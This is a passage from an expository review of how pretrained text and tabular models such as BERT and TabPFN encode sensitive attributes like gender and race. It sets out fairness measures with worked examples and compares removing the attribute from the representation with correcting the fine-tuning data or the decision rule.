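# Sensitive attributes in pretrained representations and whether fairness training must remove them

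## Pretrained models, sensitive attributes and measures of fairness

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on a large, general dataset that other people reuse as the starting point for their own tasks. A recruiting firm or a bank seldom has enough labelled records to train a large network from scratch, so it adapts an existing one, called the *pretrained backbone*. The practice is routine for text and images and has recently spread to tables of records, which many organisations use to store information about people. For example, Prior Labs, the company that develops the tabular model TabPFN, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that Creditplus Bank plans to use models derived from TabPFN to assist with car-finance decisions.

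When people reuse a pretrained network, an outsider can often infer a person's gender, race or age from the numbers the network computes about that person, even if nobody entered those facts. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally, disagree about what to do with this information.

### Backbones and their representations

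A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list that reaches the final step is the *representation* of the input, written Z. The final step, the *head*, is usually very simple. For a yes-or-no question it computes

p = σ(w · Z + b),

where w is a list of learned weights, b a learned constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nearly all the work happens before this point, and the head can use only what Z contains.

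BERT, a text model that Google researchers published in 2018, is pretrained without human labels. The developers hide 15% of the words in a huge body of text and adjust the network until it predicts them well from the words on either side. They also put a special marker at the start of every text, and the final vector at the marker's position represents the whole text, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. This vector has 768 numbers in the smaller of the original BERT models. Nobody decides what those numbers should record, so they can record anything that helps predict the hidden words, including gender. For example, a network can fill the gap in "She completed ___ residency in 2009" more accurately if it has kept track of the pronoun.

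BERT is old, but models of its type are still in use. Park, Lee and Kang (*UltraBERT*, 2026) trained new ones on two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They point out that a small fine-tuned model of this kind often matches a much larger language model on a well-defined task at a fraction of the cost.

A *tabular foundation model* does for tables roughly what BERT does for text. TabPFN is a transformer, like BERT, and Prior Labs pretrains it on artificial tables. To make each table, a program generates a random set of variables that influence one another, produces rows from them, and picks one column as the thing to predict. TabPFN-3 has therefore processed no real loan file or census form in pretraining, and any link it makes between sex and income has to come from the rows its user supplies. Some rival models, including TabDPT, do learn from real tables, as Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou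 and Aïvodji (2025) note in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*.

To get a prediction, the user hands TabPFN-3 a whole labelled table together with the unlabelled row in question. The network encodes every cell in the light of the other values in its column, and then condenses each row into one vector of fixed length. After that it compares the vectors, the labelled rows with one another and the new row with the labelled ones. For classification the output is a weighted average of the known labels,

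p = Σₙ αₙ yₙ,

where yₙ is the label of row n and the weights αₙ add up to 1 and are larger for rows that the network matches more closely to the new one. A loan applicant gets a high score, in other words, because the past applicants who look most similar to the network repaid. The newest version, which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes, has 220 million parameters, uses a row vector of 1,024 numbers and accepts up to a million rows.

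The vector that TabPFN computes for a person depends on the rest of the table, whereas a frozen BERT always returns the same vector for the same biography. Anyone who wants to inspect Z or remove sensitive information from it therefore has to specify which table they are using.

### Ways of adapting a backbone

The way to adapt a backbone that needs the least compute is to freeze it, compute Z for each labelled example and train only a new last layer. This leaves Z unchanged, including any information it contains about gender or race, and the new layer can at most give those parts of Z little weight.

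In *full fine-tuning*, the developer attaches a new head and continues training every weight in the network, so Z itself shifts towards the task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) did this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, training RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, for three passes over their data. Researchers sometimes run both full fine-tuning and head-only training on the same model for different reasons. *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026) uses full fine-tuning on a French text model to find out how well the system can do at best, and head-only training to find out how good the backbone is.

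*Low-rank adapters*, or LoRA, sit between the two. A layer of a network consists mostly of a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W frozen and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA,

where W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and r, the rank, is a small number such as 8. With d = 768, W has 589,824 entries and the correction has 12,288, about 2% as many. The correction does change Z, but each layer can move only in the few directions that a matrix of rank 8 allows.

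In *prompting*, a developer describes a task to a large language model in words, perhaps with a few solved examples, without changing the model's weights. This also works for tables if someone writes each row out as text, but *TabICLv2* (2026) reports that language models still do worse than dedicated tabular models when there is enough training data.

TabPFN normally makes *in-context predictions*, taking example rows as input while its weights stay fixed. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) writes this as Φ_θ(D, x) = ŷ, where D is the labelled table, x the new row, ŷ the predicted label and θ the frozen weights. The usual way to make a model fairer is to add a constraint while training it on the task, but in-context prediction involves no such training. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, illustrate the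 problem with a bank that predicts whether a client earns more than $50,000. The bank can still choose which example rows to supply, edit the columns or adjust the outputs. It can also fine-tune a tabular model in the ordinary way if it accepts the expense.

### Sensitive attributes and proxies

A *sensitive attribute*, written S, is a characteristic on which a decision should not unfairly depend. The usual examples are age, race and sex, and *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) notes that all three correspond to protected categories in US anti-discrimination law.

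Deleting S from the input seldom solves the problem, because other features, called *proxies*, help to predict S. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) compare this to orchestra auditions. Many orchestras have candidates play behind a curtain so that the jury cannot see whether a man or a woman is playing, but the jury can still hear the candidate's shoes, so the organisers also put down a carpet or ask candidates to take their shoes off. Data contains a great many such clues. Proxies also usually carry other useful information. Occupation, for example, helps to predict sex, but it also helps to predict income for reasons unrelated to sex, so a developer who drops every feature that correlates with S may have little left to predict with.

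A network can also combine several weak proxies for S, so Z may predict S well even when S is missing from the input. Researchers check for this by training a separate classifier, called a *probe*, to predict S from Z, though this test has its own pitfalls.

### Measures of group fairness

Let Y be 1 if an applicant is qualified and 0 if not, let Ŷ be 1 if the model selects the applicant and 0 if not, and let S be the applicant's group, either a or b.

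The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups in the rate of positive decisions:

ΔDP = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b).

Whether the applicants are qualified does not enter into it. The *true positive rate gap* concerns only those who are:

TPRₛ = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = s), ΔTPR = TPRₐ − TPR_b.

When this gap is zero, the model satisfies *equal opportunity*. The false positive rate is the corresponding share among the unqualified, FPRₛ = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = s), and *equalized odds* demands equality on both:

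TPRₐ = TPR_b and FPRₐ = FPR_b.

Under equalized odds, a person's group tells an observer nothing more about the decision once the observer knows whether the person is qualified.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for something, 500 from each group, and that a model decides as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Qualified | 250 | 150 |
| Qualified and selected | 200 | 90 |
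| Unqualified and selected | 30 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 230/500 = 0.46 | 110/500 = 0.22 |
| True positive rate | 200/250 = 0.80 | 90/150 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 30/250 = 0.12 | 20/350 ≈ 0.057 |

The demographic parity gap is 0.46 − 0.22 = 0.24, and the true positive rate gap is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. The model fails both conditions of equalized odds, since an unqualified member of group A is also about twice as likely to be selected as an unqualified member of group B. Comparing accuracy would not show these gaps, because the model decides correctly on 420 of the 500 people in each group, or 84%.

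Now replace the model with a perfect one, which selects exactly the qualified. Both true positive rates become 1 and both false positive rates 0, so equalized odds holds. The demographic parity gap is still 250/500 − 150/500 = 0.20. The reason is that each group's selection rate is a mixture of its two error-related rates. If πₛ is the share of group s that is qualified, then

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = s) = πₛ · TPRₛ + (1 − πₛ) · FPRₛ.

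Under equalized odds the rates are the same for both groups, and subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves

ΔDP = (πₐ − π_b)(TPR − FPR).

With unequal shares of qualified people, this is zero only if TPR equals FPR, which means that the model selects qualified and unqualified people equally often and is useless. Under demographic parity, the model would have to select 230 people from group B, as it does from group A. At least 80 of them would be unqualified, for a false positive rate of at least 80/350, or 0.23. Which measure is right depends on why the groups differ. If the label "qualified" itself reflects past discrimination, equal error rates on that label are weak evidence that the model is fair.

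Papers report these quantities in slightly different ways, and only some keep the sign of a gap. Steed and colleagues divide one true positive rate by the other, which gives 0.75 in the example, where the gap is 0.20. For equalized odds, papers commonly report the larger of the two gaps, here 0.20.

### Bias in Bios and ACS Income

Two tasks recur in this research. In the first, Bias in Bios, a classifier predicts a person's occupation from a short online biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, by searching for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. The job title becomes the label, and the classifier receives only the text after that opening sentence. The 28 occupations range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. The gender label comes from the pronouns in the text, so it is binary,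 and the dataset has no information on people who fit neither category.

Most fairness work uses the "scrubbed" version, which omits the subject's first name, gendered pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms. The 28 occupations give 28 true positive rate gaps, which later papers often combine into one figure, their root mean square.

The gaps follow the gender make-up of each profession. Among surgeons in the test data, 14.6% are women. A simple classifier, given biographies with names and pronouns left in, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. An employer who recruited from its output would start with a smaller share of women than the profession has. Scrubbing reduced the problem with little loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it. For the same kind of classifier, the correlation between an occupation's share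 of women and its gap fell from 0.85 to 0.74. On a balanced sample of scrubbed biographies, where guessing would be right half the time, a neural network still identified the subject's gender in 68.2% of cases. The words it relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother", and the occupation classifier gave "women" more weight after scrubbing than before. None of these classifiers used a pretrained backbone like BERT, but Steed and colleagues later fine-tuned RoBERTa on the scrubbed text.

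ACS Income is a table that Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau sends this survey to about 3.5 million households a year, and recipients are legally required to answer it. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The 2018 version has 1,664,500 records of people over 16 who work at least an hour a week and earn at least $100 a year, with ten features: age, type of employer, education, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship to the head of the household, weekly hours, sex and race. Here S is an ordinary column in the table, and a researcher has to decide whether the model may use it.

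Ding and colleagues designed ACS Income to replace UCI Adult, an extract from a 1994 census survey that more than 300 fairness papers had used. In 1994, an income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, so a model could be right about almost nine in ten of them by always predicting a low income. ACS Income keeps the $50,000 cut-off for comparison, but the cut-off is less extreme because incomes rose over the following quarter-century. On ACS Income, always guessing the more common answer gives 63.1% accuracy, logistic regression 77.1%, and gradient-boosted decision trees, long the standard method for tables, 79.7%.

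In Ding and colleagues' experiments, boosted trees with no fairness constraint predicted a high income for White people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. They correctly identified 66.5% of the White high earners and 51.7% of the Black ones, a true positive rate gap of 14.8 points. The gap was smaller on the 1994 data, at 11.5 points, although that set had about 50,000 records and the newer one about 1.6 million. More data does not close the gap because the ten features do not determine what a person earns. Two people with identical features can fall on opposite sides of the income threshold, so some errors will always remain, and the open question is how they are divided between groups.

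A developer who brings a pretrained backbone to either task thus inherits a representation that may encode S, whether or not S appears in the input. Some researchers want to remove S, arguing that a prediction cannot depend on information its input lacks. Others doubt that any information about S left in Z has much effect on the final decisions. Steed and colleagues use the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a pretrained model's biased associations survive fine-tuning and cause harm in the new task. Researchers who reject this hypothesis would rather correct the fine-tuning data, or the rule that turns scores into decisions, than change the backbone. It is also unclear whether S can be removed at all, since the features that reveal a person's gender may be the same ones that make the prediction accurate.

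## The view that sensitive information must be removed from the representation

Researchers who want S removed from the backbone argue that decisions based only on Z can differ between men and women only if Z does. If a developer makes Z look the same for both groups, later decisions based only on Z won't differ between them either. This idea predates BERT and arose after a simpler remedy failed.

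### Why deleting the column fails

US lenders usually leave race and sex out of their models because the law forbids *disparate treatment*, the use of such characteristics to decide who gets a loan. The data still contain proxies for these characteristics, some of which reveal them only in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history, which may reveal a person's gender even if no single page does.

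Lenders tend to check for proxies one feature at a time, often by correlation, and then drop the strongest ones. This misses proxies formed by combinations of features, and *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) shows that it can miss single features too. Suppose that a yes-or-no feature is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few of the group's members. Its correlation with membership is weak, but every "yes" identifies a member, so a flexible model can treat those people differently.

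A withheld attribute can reappear even in a model that has no prediction task. Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026), in *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, trained self-organizing maps, which place similar records close together on a grid, on World Values Survey answers and US census records. They withheld attributes such as age and income, but one coordinate of the resulting representation had a rank correlation of up to 0.85 with the withheld attribute. Five more familiar methods reached at most 0.44 on the same data, so how strongly the attribute shows up depends a good deal on the method. People who favour removal conclude that pruning the inputs won't work and that the developer has to change the representation Z, which combines the remaining inputs.

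### One backbone, many users

The other half of the case concerns who uses Z. In *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) propose that an impartial party, such as a regulator, turn each person's record into a representation that lacks group information, and that a vendor then build whatever classifier it likes from that representation. They expected such a representation to turn any classification algorithm into a fair one "in a black-box fashion".

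Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, add a distinction between indifferent vendors, who want accurate predictions and ignore fairness, and adversarial vendors, who set out to discriminate. If an adversarial vendor cannot produce a large gap from Z, an indifferent one cannot do so by accident, so the party that supplies Z does not have to rely on vendors' goodwill.

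Pretrained backbones fit this picture better than the models available in 2013. The company that releases one does not know what tasks people will use it for, and a small firm that adapts it may never check whether true positive rates differ between groups. Correcting one firm's classifier does not correct another's. In *FairNVT*, Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) argue that a classifier built on a pretrained image or text model can pass every fairness test while the representation still reveals S, and that unfair predictions may then appear when someone reuses the representation for a new task.

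### From prototypes to erasure

In their 2023 talk *Learning Fair Representations*, which shares its title with the paper, Zemel, Wu and colleagues trace the idea to the summer of 2010, when Richard Zemel and Toniann Pitassi visited Cynthia Dwork at Microsoft Research. Their first joint framework, published with two others in 2012, mapped each person to a randomised representation so that similar people got similar ones. However, the method required someone to supply the measure of similarity, and it gave no mapping for people outside the original data.

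The 2013 paper learned the mapping from data instead. The model has K *prototypes*, which are points in the same space as the people, and gives each person a probability of belonging to each prototype, higher for nearer ones. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. One measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original record, one measures errors in predicting Y, and the third is the fairness term,

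L_z = Σₖ |P(Z = k | S = a) − P(Z = k | S = b)|,

which is zero when both groups are spread over the prototypes in the same way. On UCI Adult, with sex as S, the largest difference for any prototype was 0.0027. To test reuse, Zemel and colleagues took a representation that they had trained with income as the task and used it to predict age. Compared with a classifier on the raw data, accuracy fell by less than 7%, and the difference between the sexes in positive predictions fell by more than 97%.

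The "black-box" claim went further than the proof. A vendor receives each person's list of K probabilities, but the fairness term makes only the average list equal across groups. That is enough if the vendor's prediction is a weighted sum of the probabilities, as it was in the paper. A more complicated classifier could still exploit group differences in how the lists vary around the average.

Later work replaced the prototypes with ordinary vectors and the averages with a stricter test. Madras and colleagues train an *encoder*, which computes Z, and an *adversary*, a network that learns to predict S from Z. Training alternates between improving the adversary and changing the encoder so that the adversary does worse. They also train a third network to reconstruct the input from Z, so that Z keeps enough information about the input.

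Madras and colleagues tested reuse on insurance and hospital records of more than 60,000 patients, where S was whether the patient was over 70. They froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on it for ten new tasks, each predicting claims for a particular medical condition. Of the five approaches compared, theirs had the smallest equalized odds gap on seven tasks. Its gap was on average about 20% smaller than that of a classifier trained on the raw records, and its accuracy was slightly lower. Another approach used a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions for the original task. Classifiers trained on that network's representation were on average about as unfair as those trained on the representation of a network with no penalty. These results fit the reuse argument, though they come from one dataset.

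All of this assumes that the developer trains the encoder. *Concept erasure* is meant for developers who download a finished backbone and would rather not change it. It adds a transformation between the frozen encoder and the head that removes S from Z. The motive in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) is that decisions on hiring or loans should not depend on an applicant's race, gender or age. The paper calls Z *guarded* against a class of classifiers if none of them predicts S better than always guessing the larger group. More recent work applies the idea to large language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), models that screened job candidates showed differences of up to 12% in interview rates between groups once the prompts contained realistic company details. Neutralising the directions in the models' activations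 that correlated with race and gender reduced this to under 1% in most cases.

### What independence guarantees

The theoretical appeal of removal rests on a short proof. Let g be any function that turns a representation into a decision, Ŷ = g(Z), and let G be the set of representations that it accepts. Write P_a and P_b for the distributions of Z in the two groups. The demographic parity gap is then

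ΔDP = P_a(G) − P_b(G).

If Z is independent of S, P_a and P_b are the same distribution, so the two terms are equal and the gap is zero for any G. This holds whether G is a linear head, a deep network or a classifier designed to discriminate.

Exact independence is hardly ever attainable, so the useful result is the approximate one. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set:

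TV = max over all sets G of |P_a(G) − P_b(G)|.

The set that a classifier accepts is one of the sets in this maximum, so |ΔDP| ≤ TV for every classifier.

TV may look impossible to measure, but it has a simple connection to probes. Take a probe that guesses group a whenever Z falls in G and group b otherwise. It is right about a share P_a(G) of group a and a share 1 − P_b(G) of group b. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of the two shares, is

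B = ½ [P_a(G) + 1 − P_b(G)] = ½ + ½ [P_a(G) − P_b(G)].

The best possible probe uses the set G that makes the last bracket as large as possible, and at that point the bracket equals TV. Its balanced accuracy B* is therefore ½ + ½ TV, which gives

|ΔDP| ≤ TV = 2B* − 1.

Madras and colleagues prove the bound by using the classifier as a probe. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) and *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) give the same relation in terms of the balanced error rate, 1 − B.

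If the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, no classifier on Z can have a demographic parity gap above 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.10. A toy representation with four possible values illustrates this.

| Value of Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Share of group B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The best probe guesses A for value 1 and B for value 4, and its guesses for the other two values don't affect its accuracy. If it guesses B for both, it classifies 40% of group A and 70% of group B correctly, which averages to 0.55. A head that accepts only people with value 1 selects 40% of one group and 30% of the other, so its gap is 0.10. A head that accepts values 1 and 4 selects half of each group and has no gap. The bound limits the largest gap that any classifier using Z can have, and an actual classifier's gap may be much smaller.

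B* is the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe, and nobody can be sure of having trained that probe. A trained probe with balanced accuracy B gives only a lower bound, TV ≥ 2B − 1, so it can show that S is present but not that S is gone. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier distinguished male-associated from female-associated words with only 49.3% accuracy, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The linear result alone would suggest a cap near zero, while the network's result shows that the cap is at least about 0.70.

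Developers who train only a last layer can avoid part of this requirement. The proof compares each classifier with a probe that has the same decision boundary, so if no *linear* probe exceeds 0.55, no linear head can have a gap above 0.10. This guarantee holds only as long as everyone who uses Z trains linear heads.

The accuracy must also be balanced. Suppose that group A makes up 90% of the people in the toy example. A is then the most likely group for all four values, so no probe is more accurate than always guessing A. Z therefore counts as guarded in Ravfogel and colleagues' sense, but the possible gap is still 0.10.

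### Independence and conditional independence

Making the representation Z independent of the sensitive attribute S guarantees demographic parity but, in general, no other fairness criterion. When the groups contain different shares of qualified people, demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds, so any useful classifier on a fully independent Z will violate equalized odds. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that it will also lose accuracy.

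Researchers who care about equalized odds ask for *conditional independence* instead, meaning that Z should carry no information about S among people with the same true label Y. The proof above then applies to the qualified and the unqualified separately. The true positive rate gap is at most the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z among the qualified, and the same bound holds for the false positive rate gap among the unqualified. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) pursue this condition in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* with two adversaries, one for each label. They also prove that when it holds exactly, no classifier on Z has a larger demographic parity gap than a perfect classifier. This follows from ΔDP = (πₐ − π_b)(TPR − FPR), since TPR − FPR cannot exceed 1.

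A probe can predict S from Z better than chance even when Z is independent of S given Y. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. If Z is a single digit that records whether the person is qualified, Z is constant within each label, so conditional independence holds perfectly. A probe that guesses A for the qualified and B for the rest is still right about 50% of group A and 70% of group B, a balanced accuracy of 0.60. The corresponding cap, 0.20, equals the demographic parity gap of the perfect classifier. A probe that finds S in Z is thus evidence against demographic parity, but it provides little evidence about equalized odds unless the researcher runs it separately for each value of Y.

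Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their notion of fairness is not generally the same as equalized odds. For occupation data, they therefore train each round's gender classifier on people from a single randomly chosen profession, because gender could be undetectable across the whole dataset but still detectable among nurses.

However, the developer then needs Y, which is specific to a task. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that no representation can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks and also allow accurate predictions on both, except in trivial cases such as equal success rates in the two groups. This weakens the reuse argument considerably, because a supplier who does not know the later tasks can promise at most demographic parity.

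### Practical attractions and premises

A lender could instead correct its decisions afterwards, for example with a separate cut-off for each group, but it would then need to know every applicant's group. Lenders seldom know this, and Sharma notes that they usually estimate it, often from surname and address. Several removal methods need the sensitive attribute only while the developer is building the system. Tang and colleagues use the labels in training but not at inference. In the tabular model of Kenfack and colleagues, a bank marks gender in the labelled example rows, and the model uses a fixed placeholder for the new client's gender.

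Not every method has this advantage. Zemel and colleagues' model uses different distance weights for the two groups, and Madras and colleagues' encoder received S as an input in their experiments on fair classification, so a firm that used either would have to ask people for S.

Removal also gives an auditor a single object to examine, the representation Z. The bound covers future classifiers, provided that they use only Z and that Z stays fixed. It no longer applies if a recruiter adds a postcode as an input alongside Z, or if a developer fine-tunes the backbone, since the new weights compute a new Z from the original input. The protection covers only the attributes that the developer chose. Z can be independent of sex and independent of race and still reveal which people are Black women, because independence from each attribute separately does not imply independence from the pair.

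The bound also requires the population to stay the same. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any classifier that does not treat everyone alike, some population breaks demographic parity completely. The classifier must accept some type of person in one group and reject some type in the other, so if the first group consists entirely of the accepted type and the second entirely of the rejected type, the gap is 1. Their example is a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, where the training set had 10,000 and 20,000. That change in proportions does not affect the bound, which depends only on the distribution within each group. A change in the kinds of people who apply from each group does weaken it. By the triangle inequality, if the distribution of Z shifts by a total variation distance of 0.05 in each group, a cap of 0.10 on the gap becomes 0.20.

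Finally, the view assumes that the user of the representation may be malicious. Lechner and colleagues distinguish malicious users from those who only want accuracy and those who want a fair classifier. Requiring every classifier on Z to be fair is the right standard for malicious users. For a user who wants a fair classifier, Z only needs to permit at least one classifier that is both fair and accurate, and it may well do so even if it contains a lot of information about S.

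## The view that the fine-tuning data or the decision rule should be corrected instead

Removing the sensitive attribute from the representation protects people against a user of the backbone who wants to discriminate. A developer who wants a fair classifier has other options, and many researchers think these work better. Some would correct the fine-tuning data, because they think the data determine how the finished classifier behaves. Others would measure and constrain the classifier's decisions, because a representation can encode gender without the classifier using it. People often hold both views.

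### The case for working on the task data

Fine-tuning adjusts weights until the predictions match the labels in the task data. If those labels favour men, a well-trained classifier will favour men too, even if its pretrained backbone is unbiased. If gender doesn't help predict the labels, fine-tuning tends to give it little weight.

A classifier can share its pretrained backbone's biases without having inherited them, so a match between the two does not by itself contradict this view. Suppose a researcher scores how strongly a backbone associates each of 28 occupations with men, then fine-tunes it on biographies and finds that the classifier favours men in the same occupations. The web pages used for pretraining and the biographies come from the same society, in which most surgeons are men. Either dataset could produce the association on its own, and the match could appear even if fine-tuning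 had erased everything the network learned about gender in pretraining. To find out whether the bias was inherited, the researcher has to clean the backbone while keeping the biographies, then do the reverse, and see which change affects the gender gap. Steed and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on text models, and Wang and Russakovsky on image models.

Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, argue that starting from a fair backbone does not prevent bias after fine-tuning. They pretrained a small network on 60% of UCI Adult, once with a penalty on the demographic parity gap and once without. They then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on the other 40%. In scatter plots of the people whom the penalised network predicted to earn a high income, men and women still formed two visible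 clusters, though less clearly than for the ordinary network. Zhang and Zhou conclude that fine-tuning itself introduces bias. But the penalty acted on the first network's decisions, so the representation may have contained sex all along, leaving the new last layer free to use it. If so, the experiment supports removing sex from the representation as much as it supports correcting the fine-tuning data.

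A better test keeps the backbone fixed and changes only the data. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) did this in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, using CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The task was to predict whether a person is blond, with gender as S. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a general photograph collection, and trained only a new last layer. With the original imbalance in the data, the equalized odds gap on the test images was 0.412. With equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women, the gap was 0.114, and accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 85.6%. Since Z was identical in both cases, the task data accounted for most of the gap.

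Balancing has helped much less with text. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *OxonFair*, fine-tuned BERT to detect hate speech on Twitter and found a true positive rate gap of 21.4 points between the genders. Resampling the smaller group up to the size of the larger one left a gap of 19.1 points, and adding copies of the texts with gendered words swapped left 16.0. On a second dataset of toxic comments, with religion as S, both remedies slightly widened the gap. Neither remedy corrects prejudiced labels, such as those taken from unfair hiring decisions.

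### Encoding an attribute and using it

The argument for constraining decisions starts from the fact that a linear head depends on Z only through the weighted sum w · Z. Suppose Z consists of a test score and a gender marker, which the head weights 1 and 0. A probe can predict gender from Z perfectly, so the bound |ΔDP| ≤ 2B* − 1 allows any gap up to 1. But changing the marker changes no decision, and if men and women have the same distribution of scores, the actual gap is zero. The people affected care about the decisions this classifier makes, which the probe does not measure because it only tests what some classifier could do with Z.

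Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, express the point with a general measure of dependence, the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation. To compute it between Z and S, one looks for the function f of Z and the function g of S whose ordinary correlation is as large as possible:

ρ(Z, S) = max over f, g of Corr(f(Z), g(S)).

The measure is 0 only if Z and S are independent, and 1 if one determines the other. For any prediction rule u,

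ρ(u(Z), S) ≤ ρ(Z, S),

because every function of u(Z) is also a function of Z. Driving the right-hand side to zero therefore forces the left-hand side to zero, but it is a stronger demand than fair predictions require. Sohn and colleagues argue that it can make a model "over-fair", sacrificing accuracy that a penalty on the predictions alone would have kept.

This shows that a head *can* ignore S, but whether trained heads do so is an empirical question. The toy example makes S easier to ignore by giving gender its own coordinate. In a real network, the directions that predict gender may also help predict the label, and ordinary training will then use them. Proponents of this view therefore want to measure the decisions.

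Lechner and colleagues show that the effect of a feature depends on the goal of whoever uses the representation, which helps explain why the two sides disagree. They prove that adding a feature never reduces the largest gap a malicious user can produce. It also never hurts a user who wants a fair and accurate classifier, since that user can ignore it. For a user who cares only about accuracy, deleting a feature can make the result more or less fair depending on which other features remain, even if the feature is uncorrelated with S.

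In some medical tasks, S itself is such a feature. The usual cut-off for anaemia is 130 grams of haemoglobin per litre of blood for men and 120 for women who are not pregnant. A classifier given the haemoglobin level but not the patient's sex has to use one cut-off for everyone. A cut-off of 120 misses anaemic men between 120 and 130, while a cut-off of 130 wrongly flags healthy women in that range. With sex as an input, it can classify everyone correctly and satisfy equalized odds exactly. Removing all information about sex from the representation would do more damage than hiding the sex column. Men have more haemoglobin on average, so a representation independent of sex could not contain the unadjusted haemoglobin level.

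A sensitive attribute that is relevant to one medical task may be a nuisance in another. Sohn and colleagues mention a model for predicting COVID-19 status whose developers controlled for patients' ethnicity and hospital location because the way hospitals had collected the data introduced bias linked to both. Someone who knows the task can tell these cases apart, but the supplier of a general backbone usually doesn't know the task.

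### What independence costs

When groups differ in their share of qualified people, any classifier that uses a representation Z independent of the sensitive attribute S must make mistakes. Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon calculate the minimum error in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

Let πₛ be the share of group s that is qualified, rₛ the share that the classifier selects and eₛ its error rate in that group. Each mistake moves the number of people selected away from the number qualified by one at most, so

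|πₛ − rₛ| ≤ eₛ.

Under demographic parity both groups have the same selection rate r. Going from πₐ to r and from r to π_b is at least as far as going straight from πₐ to π_b, and therefore

eₐ + e_b ≥ |πₐ − r| + |r − π_b| ≥ |πₐ − π_b|.

In the example of 1,000 applicants, half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified, so the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.2 if the classifier selects the same share of each. A classifier that selects 40% of each group makes at least 50 mistakes in each, an error rate of 0.1. If it selects 46%, it makes at least 20 mistakes in group A and 80 in group B. At least one group always has an error rate of 0.1 or more, and since the groups are equally large, accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

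This is a limit on near-perfect classifiers. The original model in the example is right about 84% of each group, so its error rates already sum to 0.32, and the bound alone does not force it to lose any accuracy. The bound also loosens if the developer tolerates some gap:

eₐ + e_b ≥ |πₐ − π_b| − |ΔDP|.

Zhao and Gordon's experiment on UCI Adult gives a sense of how much is lost in practice when gender is removed from a representation. In the training data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women had a high income, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. They trained a network with an adversary trained to recover gender from the last hidden layer, and varied the adversary's weight.

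| Weight of the adversary | Demographic parity gap | Sum of the groups' error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Most of the gap disappeared with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only 0.004. The experiment therefore supports moderate removal rather than requiring complete independence.

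The bound applies to every classifier that satisfies demographic parity, including one that does so through a penalty or a separate cut-off for each group, because the proof does not use the representation. A developer who works on the decisions is better off only because they can choose another criterion. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a perfect classifier satisfies both equalized odds and *accuracy parity*, the requirement that the groups have equal error rates, however much their base rates differ.

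### Why no representation is fair for every task

A supplier cannot avoid this drawback by making Z satisfy equalized odds instead if Z has to serve two tasks. This follows from an impossibility result by Lechner and colleagues, whose proof is little more than counting.

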